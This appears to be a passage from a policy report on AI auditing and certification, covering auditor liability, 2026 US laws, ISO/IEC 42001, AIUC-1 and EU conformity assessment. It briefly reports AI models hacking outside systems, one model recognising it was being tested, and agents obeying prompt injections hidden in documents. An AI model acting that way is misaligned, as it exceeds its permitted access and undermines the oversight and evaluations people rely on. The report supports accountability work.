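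The vendor then replies, and its objection may be valid. Perhaps many of the rejected women had let their nursing registration lapse, and the tool was applying a legal requirement. The assessor should check this and attach the reply to her report whether or not she accepts it. But a vendor that gains from delay can argue for months, so the contract should say who can end the dispute. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does this, although everyone it names is part of OpenAI's structure.

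The next step is to allow time to fix the problem. If 300 returning women apply each month and the tool wrongly rejects one in ten, 60 of them will miss out on an interview during a 60-day repair period. Recruiters should read those applications themselves until the tool is fixed. The deadline also has to apply automatically. In software security, Google's Project Zero normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details, whether or not the vendor has fixed it.

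Publishing findings is harder for a frontier model than for a hiring tool, because a report that explains how to defeat a safeguard helps attackers. An assessor can report that a flaw exists and how severe it is, but withhold the method. Publication fails when a redaction removes the finding along with the method, or when outsiders cannot see the criteria. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune in August that the White House would not publicly release a framework for evaluating AI models, which it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Without the criteria, the public cannot tell how much a pass under that framework means.

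Somebody then has to decide what to do about a finding, and it can easily go unaddressed without anyone having rejected it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outsider's report can be brushed aside too. One remedy is to have a named executive record whether the company will fix the problem, restrict the system or accept the risk, and why. There is a precedent in American securities law, which since 2002 has required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. They risk prison if they knowingly certify a false one.

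After the repair, the assessor tests again. She needs fresh applications, because the vendor could have adjusted the tool to handle only the ones in her report. She also has to check that the fix did not move the harm to another group, such as men who took time off to care for a parent. Retests often don't happen because nobody budgeted for them or secured access beyond the date of the report. Desai describes a scheme from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI certifier AIUC that includes quarterly retesting.

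If the problem remains, there has to be a sanction. The hospital group can withhold payment or cancel the contract, and a regulator might fine the vendor. But a sanction can be too mild to matter or too drastic to use often. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned. An auditor who finds a moderately weak safeguard cannot count on a response that drastic.

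If each of these seven steps works nine times in ten and the steps fail independently, a finding that needs all seven has only about a 48% chance of getting through (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

### Why better tools have not solved this

Most audit software helps with the work before the draft report. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and examined 435 audit tools. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but judged that these often fell short of supporting accountability. They want tool developers to look beyond evaluation to discovering harms and to advocacy, which means getting somebody to act on the result.

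The hiring tool illustrates both gaps. An assessor could use a standard software package to compare the interview rates of men and women in an afternoon. The package would not reveal the problem with career breaks unless somebody thought to record them, and the people most likely to suggest this are women who have been turned down. It also cannot compel the vendor to respond to the results.

Better software, such as a shared register of findings, could show which findings have passed their deadline and whether anyone has tested the repair. But it cannot give anyone the right to see the report or the power to punish a vendor that ignores it. The study also predates much of the recent growth in automated auditing. Tools such as Petri have since made testing faster, which may leave auditors with more findings and no better way to get anyone to act on them.

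### Holding the auditor to account

Auditors make mistakes, and some slant their opinions to please a client. If a system passes an assessment and later causes harm, the assessor, the developer or the organisation using the system might have to pay. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the question of who should pay as almost entirely unresolved. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the field and leaves insurers with little basis for covering their work.

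Courts have faced a similar problem in accounting. In 1924 the firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was insolvent. A lender called Ultramares relied on the certificate and lost money. New York's highest court ruled in 1931 that the lender could sue the accountants for fraud but not for ordinary negligence. The judges feared that one careless mistake would otherwise expose accountants to unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with. American states now differ on which third parties can sue accountants for negligence. Under a strict version of the rule, the hospital group could bring a negligence claim against an assessor it had hired, but a rejected applicant could not.

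A claimant also has to show that the opinion fell below some standard, and AI auditing has few. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps the client define "good" in every engagement. Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI described testing an agent's components one at a time and then judging the whole "probably safe to use". It would be hard to prove such a judgement negligent. The lack of standards can also hurt careful auditors, because they can't show that they followed accepted rules.

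Even where the law is clear, a penalty deters only if somebody is likely to catch the false opinion. Suppose a lenient report brings an audit firm $200,000 in repeat business, and inspectors catch one false report in twenty. The penalty must exceed $4 million to make leniency unprofitable. If they catch one in five, $1 million is enough. A $4 million penalty could bankrupt a small firm well before it was paid in full, so more frequent inspection may do more good than a larger fine. Compulsory insurance would give victims someone to collect from, but it would weaken the deterrent unless insurers charged careless auditors more. Brown told Fathom that he wants the profession to have specialist insurance instead of general liability policies.

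A public register makes inspection easier, because the state knows who the auditors are and can remove one from the list. But if anyone can join, being listed is little evidence of an auditor's quality. Financial auditing goes further than registration. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the work of firms that audit American listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years, and can fine them or revoke their registration. An AI equivalent would reopen a sample of completed audits, examine the evidence and repeat some of the tests.

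Loss of a licence is the harshest penalty. A single case of fraud can destroy an auditor. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the new state laws, cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had approved Enron's accounts. That risk did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts, and the firm collapsed after investors had lost their money. Its collapse also cut the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, which gave regulators a reason to hesitate before closing another. Frontier AI has so few qualified assessors that a regulator might hesitate even longer. Gujarat's pollution board already had the power to disqualify auditors, but it had no routine second measurements to use in deciding whom to disqualify.

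### Whether AI auditing should become a profession

Doctors and accountants answer to professional bodies as well as to courts. Groves and colleagues considered whether AI assurance should develop similar institutions, which might include training, certificates of competence for individuals, codes of conduct and membership bodies. They interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, write technical standards or train others to do so.

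The main argument for accrediting auditors is that clients cannot judge their competence. Brown told Fathom that he feels bad for clients, because people's LinkedIn profiles "sound amazing" and clients cannot tell whether those people have ever done the work. He would build accreditation before any other part of the system. A profession could also help an auditor resist pressure from her own employer, because the risk of losing her personal licence for signing a false opinion gives her a good reason to refuse when her firm wants to keep a client happy.

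The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each they need or how to apply it. Few people have all three, and an expert on hiring law may know nothing about biological weapons. Groves and colleagues therefore recommend certificates in separate tracks, so that auditors can show which expertise they have.

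Their interviewees also doubted that certification would solve the field's problems. They disagreed about who should award certificates, and some feared that certification would not make practice consistent enough to improve it. Others said technical standards can narrow an audit to whatever the standard covers. A certification exam would have a similar weakness, because it is easier to test whether candidates can recite a risk-management process than whether they would notice that a model had recognised that it was being tested.

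Licensing can also shut out useful critics. Depending on how it defines an audit, a law that reserves "audits" for registered professionals could block tests by university teams and newspapers, including studies like Gender Shades. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring registration only for those who issue the formal opinions that regulators or customers rely on.

Groves and colleagues use "third-party" only for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review, and call a hired outside auditor a second party. By that definition, a frontier developer that hires its own auditor is not getting a third-party audit.

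### What the 2026 American instruments require

Three states enacted laws on AI auditors in 2026. Only Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo audits, which must take place every year. California's two laws regulate the auditors, while Virginia's HB 797 asks a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI.

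*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers. Companies set up internal controls on their models, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes the problems. The accord covers more of the process from finding problems to fixing them than many laws do, but everyone involved either works for the company or is an outside contractor paid by it.

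The table is based on the Transparency Coalition's summary for the state laws, Mascellino and Desai for the accord, and the Institute for Security and Technology for OpenAI's proposal. A dash means there is no rule on that point in these sources.

| Instrument | Who may audit | Access | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | An independent third party, every year | The law sets requirements | The law sets requirements for publishing and keeping results | — |
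| California SB 813 (enacted) | Independent verification organisations (IVOs), under standards that working groups will help set | — | — | — |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Only auditors on a state register | — | — | Unregistered firms may not offer or conduct AI audits |
| Virginia HB 797 (enacted) | A commission will recommend how to license IVOs | — | — | None yet; licensing needs another law |
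| White House accord (signed, voluntary) | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no definition of independence or qualifications | — | Reports go to a board committee | None |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint (proposal) | A stronger federal centre would evaluate frontier models | Illinois's rules, if Congress copied them whole | Illinois's rules, if Congress copied them whole | — |

The accord was given deadlines in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, which the companies write themselves.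 Starting early makes sense because hiring takes time, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

Nor can anyone compel the companies to keep to these dates. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The task force that is to put it into practice, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Public embarrassment and the threat of legislation may still have some effect. The accord itself refers to possible laws or regulations later, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

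Congress has been slow to follow. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted law in early August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on intimate images posted without consent. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. Another draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, has provisions on liability and evaluation, but Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes it as unlikely to advance in its current form.

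Anthropic circulated a bill of its own, and OpenAI published a blueprint in June that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls "reverse federalism". Under the blueprint, Congress would turn recent and pending state laws, including Illinois's, into federal law, then bar states from making their own. This could extend annual audits nationwide, but it would also stop states from tightening the rules if the first audits proved too weak.

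State AI laws face federal pressure. In December 2025, Trump created a task force to challenge state laws that were not "minimally burdensome" and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). A developer planning its first Illinois audit therefore cannot be sure how long the audit requirement will last.

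### Whether approved verifiers would protect the public or the developers

An IVO holds power that would otherwise belong to a public inspector, and critics fear that developers would benefit more than the public, partly by gaining protection from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813, in 2025, would have given developers certified by a private body some protection against claims for injury. The Transparency Coalition's summary of the enacted law mentions standards and procedures for verifiers but no such protection. Lawmakers elsewhere could easily revive the idea, because it gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification.

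Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 2% to 0.5%. A developer that would have to pay for the accident saves $1.5 million in expected damages, so it buys the safeguard. If a certificate protects the developer from being sued and the verifier doesn't require the safeguard, the developer saves $1 million by leaving it out, and the public bears the extra $1.5 million in expected harm. When a certificate gives this protection, safety depends on the verifier requiring at least as much care as a court would have.

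Fathom replies that legal clarity is meant to define each party's obligations and liability and give injured people some recourse, not to shield anyone from the consequences of shoddy work. This answers the objection better for auditors than for developers. Fathom also considers it a problem that organisations using AI cannot rely on an evaluation as part of a legal defence, so it wants a favourable opinion to carry some weight in court.

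The law can give a certificate more or less weight. A certificate could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The presumption could lapse if the developer hid records from the auditor, changed the system after the test or missed a deadline for repairs. Developers would then have a financial reason to act on findings, whereas full immunity would remove that reason once they were certified.

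The other fear is that developers will capture the verification system. Verifiers who compete for developers' business face the same temptation as New York's emissions stations, and developers may also gain influence over the standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the head of the Super Intelligence Force may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. People also move between the two sides, though such moves do not show bias. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined a California state agency, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

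Supporters of private verifiers answer that governments lack the staff and speed to do this work alone. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out one version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that fell short. Supporters can add that public agencies are open to capture too, and that a government can use safety testing to favour friendly companies.

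The reply is more convincing on speed than on capture. A state that cannot assess AI systems well enough to regulate them directly may also be unable to tell which verifier has become lenient. It would need enough expertise and money to check the verifiers' work. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, is a step towards this public role. Ziosi describes it as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

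In California, working groups will help set the standards for verifiers under SB 813. Developers and audit firms can afford to send specialists to every meeting, while the people an AI system might harm usually cannot. The state could pay for some of those people to attend, and publish the groups' drafts with the name of whoever asked for each change.

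## What an AI certificate shows and what it leaves out

Companies can already buy certificates for their AI work, whatever standards California's working groups settle on. Suppose the hospital group asks the hiring vendor for proof that its tool is fair, and the vendor sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited firm. The certificate is genuine, but it covers how the vendor manages its AI work, and the firm could issue it without comparing the interview rates of men and women.

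A buyer can find out what an AI certificate shows and leaves out by asking five questions. The table applies them to A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, a California company that sells software for automating office work.

| Question | Answer for Automation Anywhere | What a buyer should do next |
|---|---|---|
| What object did the certifier certify? | The management system behind the company's AI automation products, run from San Jose | Check that the scope includes the product on offer |
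| Against which standard? | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, with version 1.2 of the company's statement of applicability | Ask for that statement |
| Who issued it, and who accredits the issuer? | A-LIGN, a certification firm | Look the firm up in the accreditor's own list |
| On what evidence? | The certificate contains no findings | Ask the company for the audit report |
| Until when? | 21 October 2028, three years after the decision | Ask A-LIGN whether the certificate is still in force |

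The scope names several kinds of product, including AI agents, but A-LIGN says in the small print that it has not certified any of the company's products, "in-scope or outside of the scope". The *statement of applicability* is the company's own list of the controls it applies, with its reasons for leaving out others. Two companies certified against the same standard can therefore have quite different lists.

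### How an ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

A management system is the set of policies and processes an organisation uses to set objectives and try to meet them. ISO/IEC 42001 lists the requirements for a management system that governs AI. ISO and IEC publish the standard but leave certification to private firms, and national bodies accredit those firms.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for certifiers of management systems. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for AI, which accreditors can use as criteria (ISO/IEC, 2025). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditor of certification bodies, combines the two sets of rules and is a good guide to what a certifier has to do.

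The vendor first proposes a scope, and the certifier must make sure it covers all the significant processes and risks. The vendor also discloses who advised it on its management system and whether it intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit adequately without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the two agree on access.

In stage 1, the auditors review documents to learn how the vendor designed its system and whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, usually on site, they interview staff, watch them work and inspect records to see whether the vendor follows its own policies. Suppose one policy requires a comparison of men's and women's interview rates before every release. If the vendor skipped the comparison for one release, that is a *nonconformity*, a failure to meet a specific requirement. If the vendor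 ran the comparison and found a large disparity, the auditors check whether it then did what its own rules require. If those rules are weak, the auditors may find no nonconformity even though the tool is unfair.

The auditors see only a sample, and every audit report must include a disclaimer saying so. If the vendor skipped the comparison for 5 of its 50 releases and the auditor picks 5 releases at random, she has a 58% chance of seeing no gap.

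A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its intended results, and the certifier must verify the repair before granting a certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier need only accept the vendor's plan for fixing it. A vendor can therefore receive a new certificate while known minor faults remain unrepaired. The audit report is confidential, so the buyer won't see these faults unless the vendor shares it.

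Someone outside the audit team decides whether to certify. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit within 12 months and then at least once a calendar year. These audits can be narrower than the original, but they always cover earlier nonconformities, complaints and changes. A full recertification audit follows in the third year. Between audits, the certifier can investigate a complaint without notice. It must suspend the certificate if the vendor refuses the scheduled audits or seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements.

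ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certifier from consulting for its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits under another name. An auditor who finds a problem may not recommend a specific solution. Under these rules, the consultancy that had designed the vendor's compliance programme could not have certified it. But the client still chooses and pays its certifier, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat.

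### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certificate came from Schellman, Desai's firm, which is accredited by the American accreditor ANAB. Anthropic called the certificate independent validation of its framework for managing AI risks, which it said includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended".

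To certify Anthropic's management system, Schellman had to establish that Anthropic has processes for testing its models and follows them. It did not have to establish that any Claude model behaves as intended, and Anthropic has released many models since the original audit. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, affected real people during AISI's hacking exercise. That incident doesn't contradict the certificate. A working management system should lead a company to test its models, investigate what went wrong and change its practice as a result, but a company can do all of this well while its models still misbehave.

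The dates suggest that Schellman had little experience as an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier when it certified Anthropic. According to Sensiba, which is also a certifier, Schellman received ANAB's first accreditation for the standard in September 2024. Anthropic announced its certification about four months later. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements specifically for AI certifiers, did not exist for another half a year, so Schellman certified Anthropic under the general rules.

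The exact scope is stated on the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through its online trust centre. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the certification but gives no scope. Anthropic lists the certification on a help page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and refers users of its consumer products to a different page. The same certificates may therefore not apply to both business customers and people using the free chatbot.

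### Schemes that test the product

Companies that want to put a mark of conformity on an AI product need a separate product scheme under ISO/IEC 17065. According to ISO/IEC, such a scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work.

In 2025 the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes testing the product itself. Schellman, its first authorised auditor, describes the process. AIUC first helps the client fix gaps in its policies and technology. It then tests the agent for faults such as invented facts, data leaks, unsafe tool use and *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads). An outside auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. According to Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI software to auditors and holds the certificate,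 the tests involve thousands of adversarial scenarios and take place at least quarterly.

This is closer to what the hospital group needs, since somebody has tried to make the product fail, but the number of tests still needs interpreting. KPMG (2026), the accounting and advisory firm, reports that its aIQ Capture platform went through more than 900 technical tests. If 900 independent tests of a single claim found no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.33%. If the tests were spread evenly over nine kinds of fault, each would get 100 tests, and the limit for each would be about 3%. A buyer therefore needs the number of tests and failures for each kind of fault.

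The sequence also raises a question about independence, because AIUC sets the standard, helps clients meet it and runs the tests that the auditor relies on. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor and never as an adviser, which keeps the final decision separate. But a tester who has just helped repair a product may test hardest for the faults they already know about. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier of management systems could not give a client this kind of help. An underwriter would have good reason to test strictly if it had to pay when a certified agent caused a loss, but not if it earned most of its income from certification. The auditor could guard against biased testing by writing and running some of the tests itself, without telling AIUC or the client what they contain.

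In October 2026 the accountants' body AICPA joined AIUC in offering a review that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. SOC 2 is an older and much more widely used form of assurance, in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, which makes it stronger evidence.

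The pairing makes sense because the two checks miss different things. An agent can resist every attack in AIUC's tests even if the company selling it lets former employees keep their passwords. Even perfect password controls don't stop an agent from obeying instructions hidden in an invoice. Both checks could miss that the hiring tool rejects women returning from a career break. The version of the criteria used for each check also matters to buyers, since AIUC revises its standard every quarter. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that AICPA is consulting on changes to the SOC 2 criteria.

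### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 43, the provider does the assessment itself for most of the uses on the Act's list. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

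| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | An outside body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised European standards or specifications and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
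| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | Usually the outside body that assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |

The outside bodies are called *notified bodies* because national governments designate them and notify the European Commission of their choice. For a biometric system, a notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can demand the training data and further tests, and it can inspect the model's parameters if everything else is insufficient. Its certificate lasts at most four years, or five for AI in regulated products.

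The hiring tool is in the self-assessment group. From December 2027 its vendor will check its own documents, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. A hospital manager who sees the mark could easily assume that an inspector has examined the tool, when the vendor may be the only one who has. The declaration still carries more legal weight than a brochure, because national authorities can demand its supporting documents and fine a provider that breaks its obligations. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the authorities act after the sale, so the hospital group has to decide whether to buy the tool before any such check.

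An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not certify that an organization complies with the law. The rules for certifiers include a note that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

### The case for certifying outcomes

All of these schemes concern the provider's processes or the system's outputs. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the Digital Trust Council, which advocates certification, distinguishes *responsible AI*, which is about a company's internal practice, from *trustworthy AI*, which is about effects that outsiders can verify. It argues that certificates should cover those effects, including whether a system does any good.

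The comparison covers ten instruments, from laws to benchmarks, each rated strong, partial or none on several dimensions. The table shows three of those dimensions: impact, outside assurance and whether buyers can use the result as a signal.

| Instrument | Impact | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation and assessment tools | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD AI principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | None |
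| AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST | Partial | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark | None | Partial | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd, an engineers' certification | Partial | Strong | Partial |
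| Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | None | None |

No instrument receives a strong score for impact, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A company could therefore satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's rules and NIST's framework with a product that helps nobody. This finding is plausible because most of the instruments were designed to control risk.

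The scores are the researchers' judgements from desk research, and some are debatable. The researchers rate assurance under the EU AI Act as strong, although the providers of most listed high-risk uses assess themselves. They give ISO/IEC 42001 no credit as a market signal, although Anthropic, KPMG and Fieldguide all advertise it to customers. They describe eight dimensions but print only seven, and their reasons for the scores are in a separate annex. The table is more useful for seeing what each instrument is for than for ranking them.

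The argument that certificates change outcomes starts from Akerlof's market for lemons, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply to investors as well as buyers. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. Voluntary disclosure is a poor remedy because a company that discloses its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, competitors and anyone who wants to sue, while a competitor that discloses nothing avoids that risk.

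They want a certification scheme to meet five requirements:

1. It produces standardised results, so that buyers can compare systems.
2. It evaluates systems in use, with their users and safeguards, and keeps doing so after release.
3. It measures benefits as well as risks.
4. It is governed independently of the AI industry.
5. It turns the results into a signal that non-experts can act on.

The scheme would have tiers. A company could enter with evidence of safety and transparency, and would need progressively stronger evidence of benefit to move up. The design draws on LEED, which rates green buildings at four levels, and on the hierarchy of evidence in medicine, which ranks randomised trials above expert opinion.

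Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the objection that companies lack the means to measure all this by arguing that frontier developers already hold test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so certifiers mainly need to standardise and verify them. They answer critics who see law as the more legitimate instrument by saying that law sets a minimum but moves slowly, and that certificates can work alongside it. They cite a law that Connecticut's governor signed in June 2026 to create a pilot programme for IVOs, which brings the number of states with laws on AI verifiers to at least four. They concede that a certificate will change little if buyers ignore it, and want purchasers, insurers and regulators to build it into their decisions. SOC 2 spread this way, after large customers began to demand it from suppliers.

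The reply about feasibility is the weakest of these. Most of the evidence developers already hold comes from testing models before release, the kind of evidence the same paper criticises for missing real effects. Much of the rest comes from the developers' own monitoring, so a certifier would miss whatever that monitoring missed.

The paper also doesn't explain how a certifier would know that a system caused a benefit. If the hospital group fills vacancies in 45 days instead of 60 after buying the hiring tool, the tool may be the reason, or the group may have raised nurses' pay in the same month. Quicker hiring might also disadvantage women returning from a career break. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want affected communities to help define benefit, but they give no rule for cases where the communities and the customer disagree, which certifiers would need to produce comparable scores.

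They also do not identify who would pay certifiers that have no conflict of interest with the industry. Evidence of everyday benefit has little bearing on rare disasters, because a frontier model could help millions of people every day and still help one person make a biological weapon. Certifying outcomes works much better for a hiring tool or a tutoring program, whose effects accumulate quickly and in large numbers, than for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models.

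### When a certificate should lapse

Suppose the hiring vendor gets its certificates in January, retrains the tool on new applications in March, and lets it email candidates in May. Whether the certificates should remain valid depends on what they certify.

Under the rules NABCB sets out, a certified company must tell its certifier "without delay" about anything that may affect its management system. The examples include new owners, new key staff, a different scope and major changes to processes, but not a retrained model or a new tool. Leaving these out is reasonable, since a management system exists to handle such changes, as long as the company repeated its risk assessment and tests. If it didn't, the certifier may not find out until the next surveillance visit, which could be most of a year away.

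A product certificate should be much easier to invalidate, because it rests on tests of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse when a key assumption stops being true. That would work well here, provided that the certificate lists its assumptions, including the system's model version, standing instructions, filters, tools and purpose.

| Change to the system | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Product certificate |
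|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Stands if the vendor followed its own change procedure | Suspended until the new version passes the same tests |
| A new tool, such as email | Stands if the vendor has assessed the new risks | Does not cover any use of the tool until someone has tested it |
| A weaker filter or none | Stands if an authorised person approved the change | Claims about safeguards end at once |
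| Sale for a new purpose, such as promotions | The certifier checks whether the scope covers it | A new assessment |
| An incident that contradicts a certified claim | An unannounced audit | That claim is suspended during the investigation |

Giving an AI system a new tool usually matters more than retraining it. When a screening system ranks applicants wrongly, it gives the recruiter bad advice, which she may notice. Once the system can also send email, it can reject applicants before anyone reviews the ranking, and tests run before it had email access did not cover that risk.

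Regular retesting helps only if it keeps up with releases. If a vendor issues a new version every month and the certifier tests whichever version is running once a quarter, two in three versions never get tested. Tying retests to releases would be better. The EU's rules come close to this by requiring providers to repeat the conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Without a limit in the plan, almost any change could pass as planned. To set one, the hiring vendor could declare in advance that it will retrain monthly and withdraw any version in which women's interview rate falls below an agreed share of men's.

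Sometimes a supplier makes the change. The scope of Automation Anywhere's certificate includes language models it uses through services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. If one of these suppliers updates a model, the product may behave differently even though Automation Anywhere hasn't changed it. Companies in this position can ask their suppliers to keep a model version fixed for a stated period, or at least to give notice of updates. They can then rerun their own tests before switching.

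If every change immediately cancelled a certificate, a vendor would have a reason to delay fixing a security hole. Certifiers could instead let the vendor release urgent fixes right away and give it 30 days to pass a retest. Until the vendor passes, a public register would list the certificate as provisional. The hospital group could check the register before signing its contract and again before installing each new version.

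## How to tell whether an audit changed anything, with evidence from other industries

To tell whether an audit helped anyone, researchers have to trace its effects to the people the audited system affects and estimate how they would have fared without the audit. A certificate doesn't show whether the audit helped, even if it is up to date.

### From an audit to a better outcome

An audit succeeds when an assessor completes it and finds a problem, the developer acts on the finding, the system changes, and people are better off as a result. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. The table gives examples of that evidence for the hiring tool that turns away women returning from a career break.

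| Link | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Audit held | A dated report that names the version tested and the assessor's access | A badge on the vendor's website |
| Problem found | A disparity that the vendor did not already know about | The number of findings |
| Developer acts | A dated decision that departs from the vendor's earlier plan | A promise to take the findings seriously |
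| System changes | A retest of the new version on fresh applications | The vendor's note that it has closed the issue |
| People are better off | Returning women get more interviews than they would have had without the audit | Returning women get more interviews than last year |

The number of findings is weak evidence of whether an audit changed anything, because it depends on the assessor as well as the system. Ibanez and Toffel (2017) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* that even the timing of an inspection can change how strict the inspector is. If a vendor's findings fall from twelve to four in a year, the product may have improved, or the assessor may have been more lenient.

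The last link is the hardest to prove because nobody can observe the same year both with and without the audit. Researchers call the unobserved version the *counterfactual* and usually estimate it from a comparison group. A badly chosen group can make a useless audit look effective.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

A selection effect is a difference between audited and unaudited firms that existed before the audit. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, gives an extreme example. The federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), runs a voluntary programme whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but firms need a below-average rate to join and stay in.

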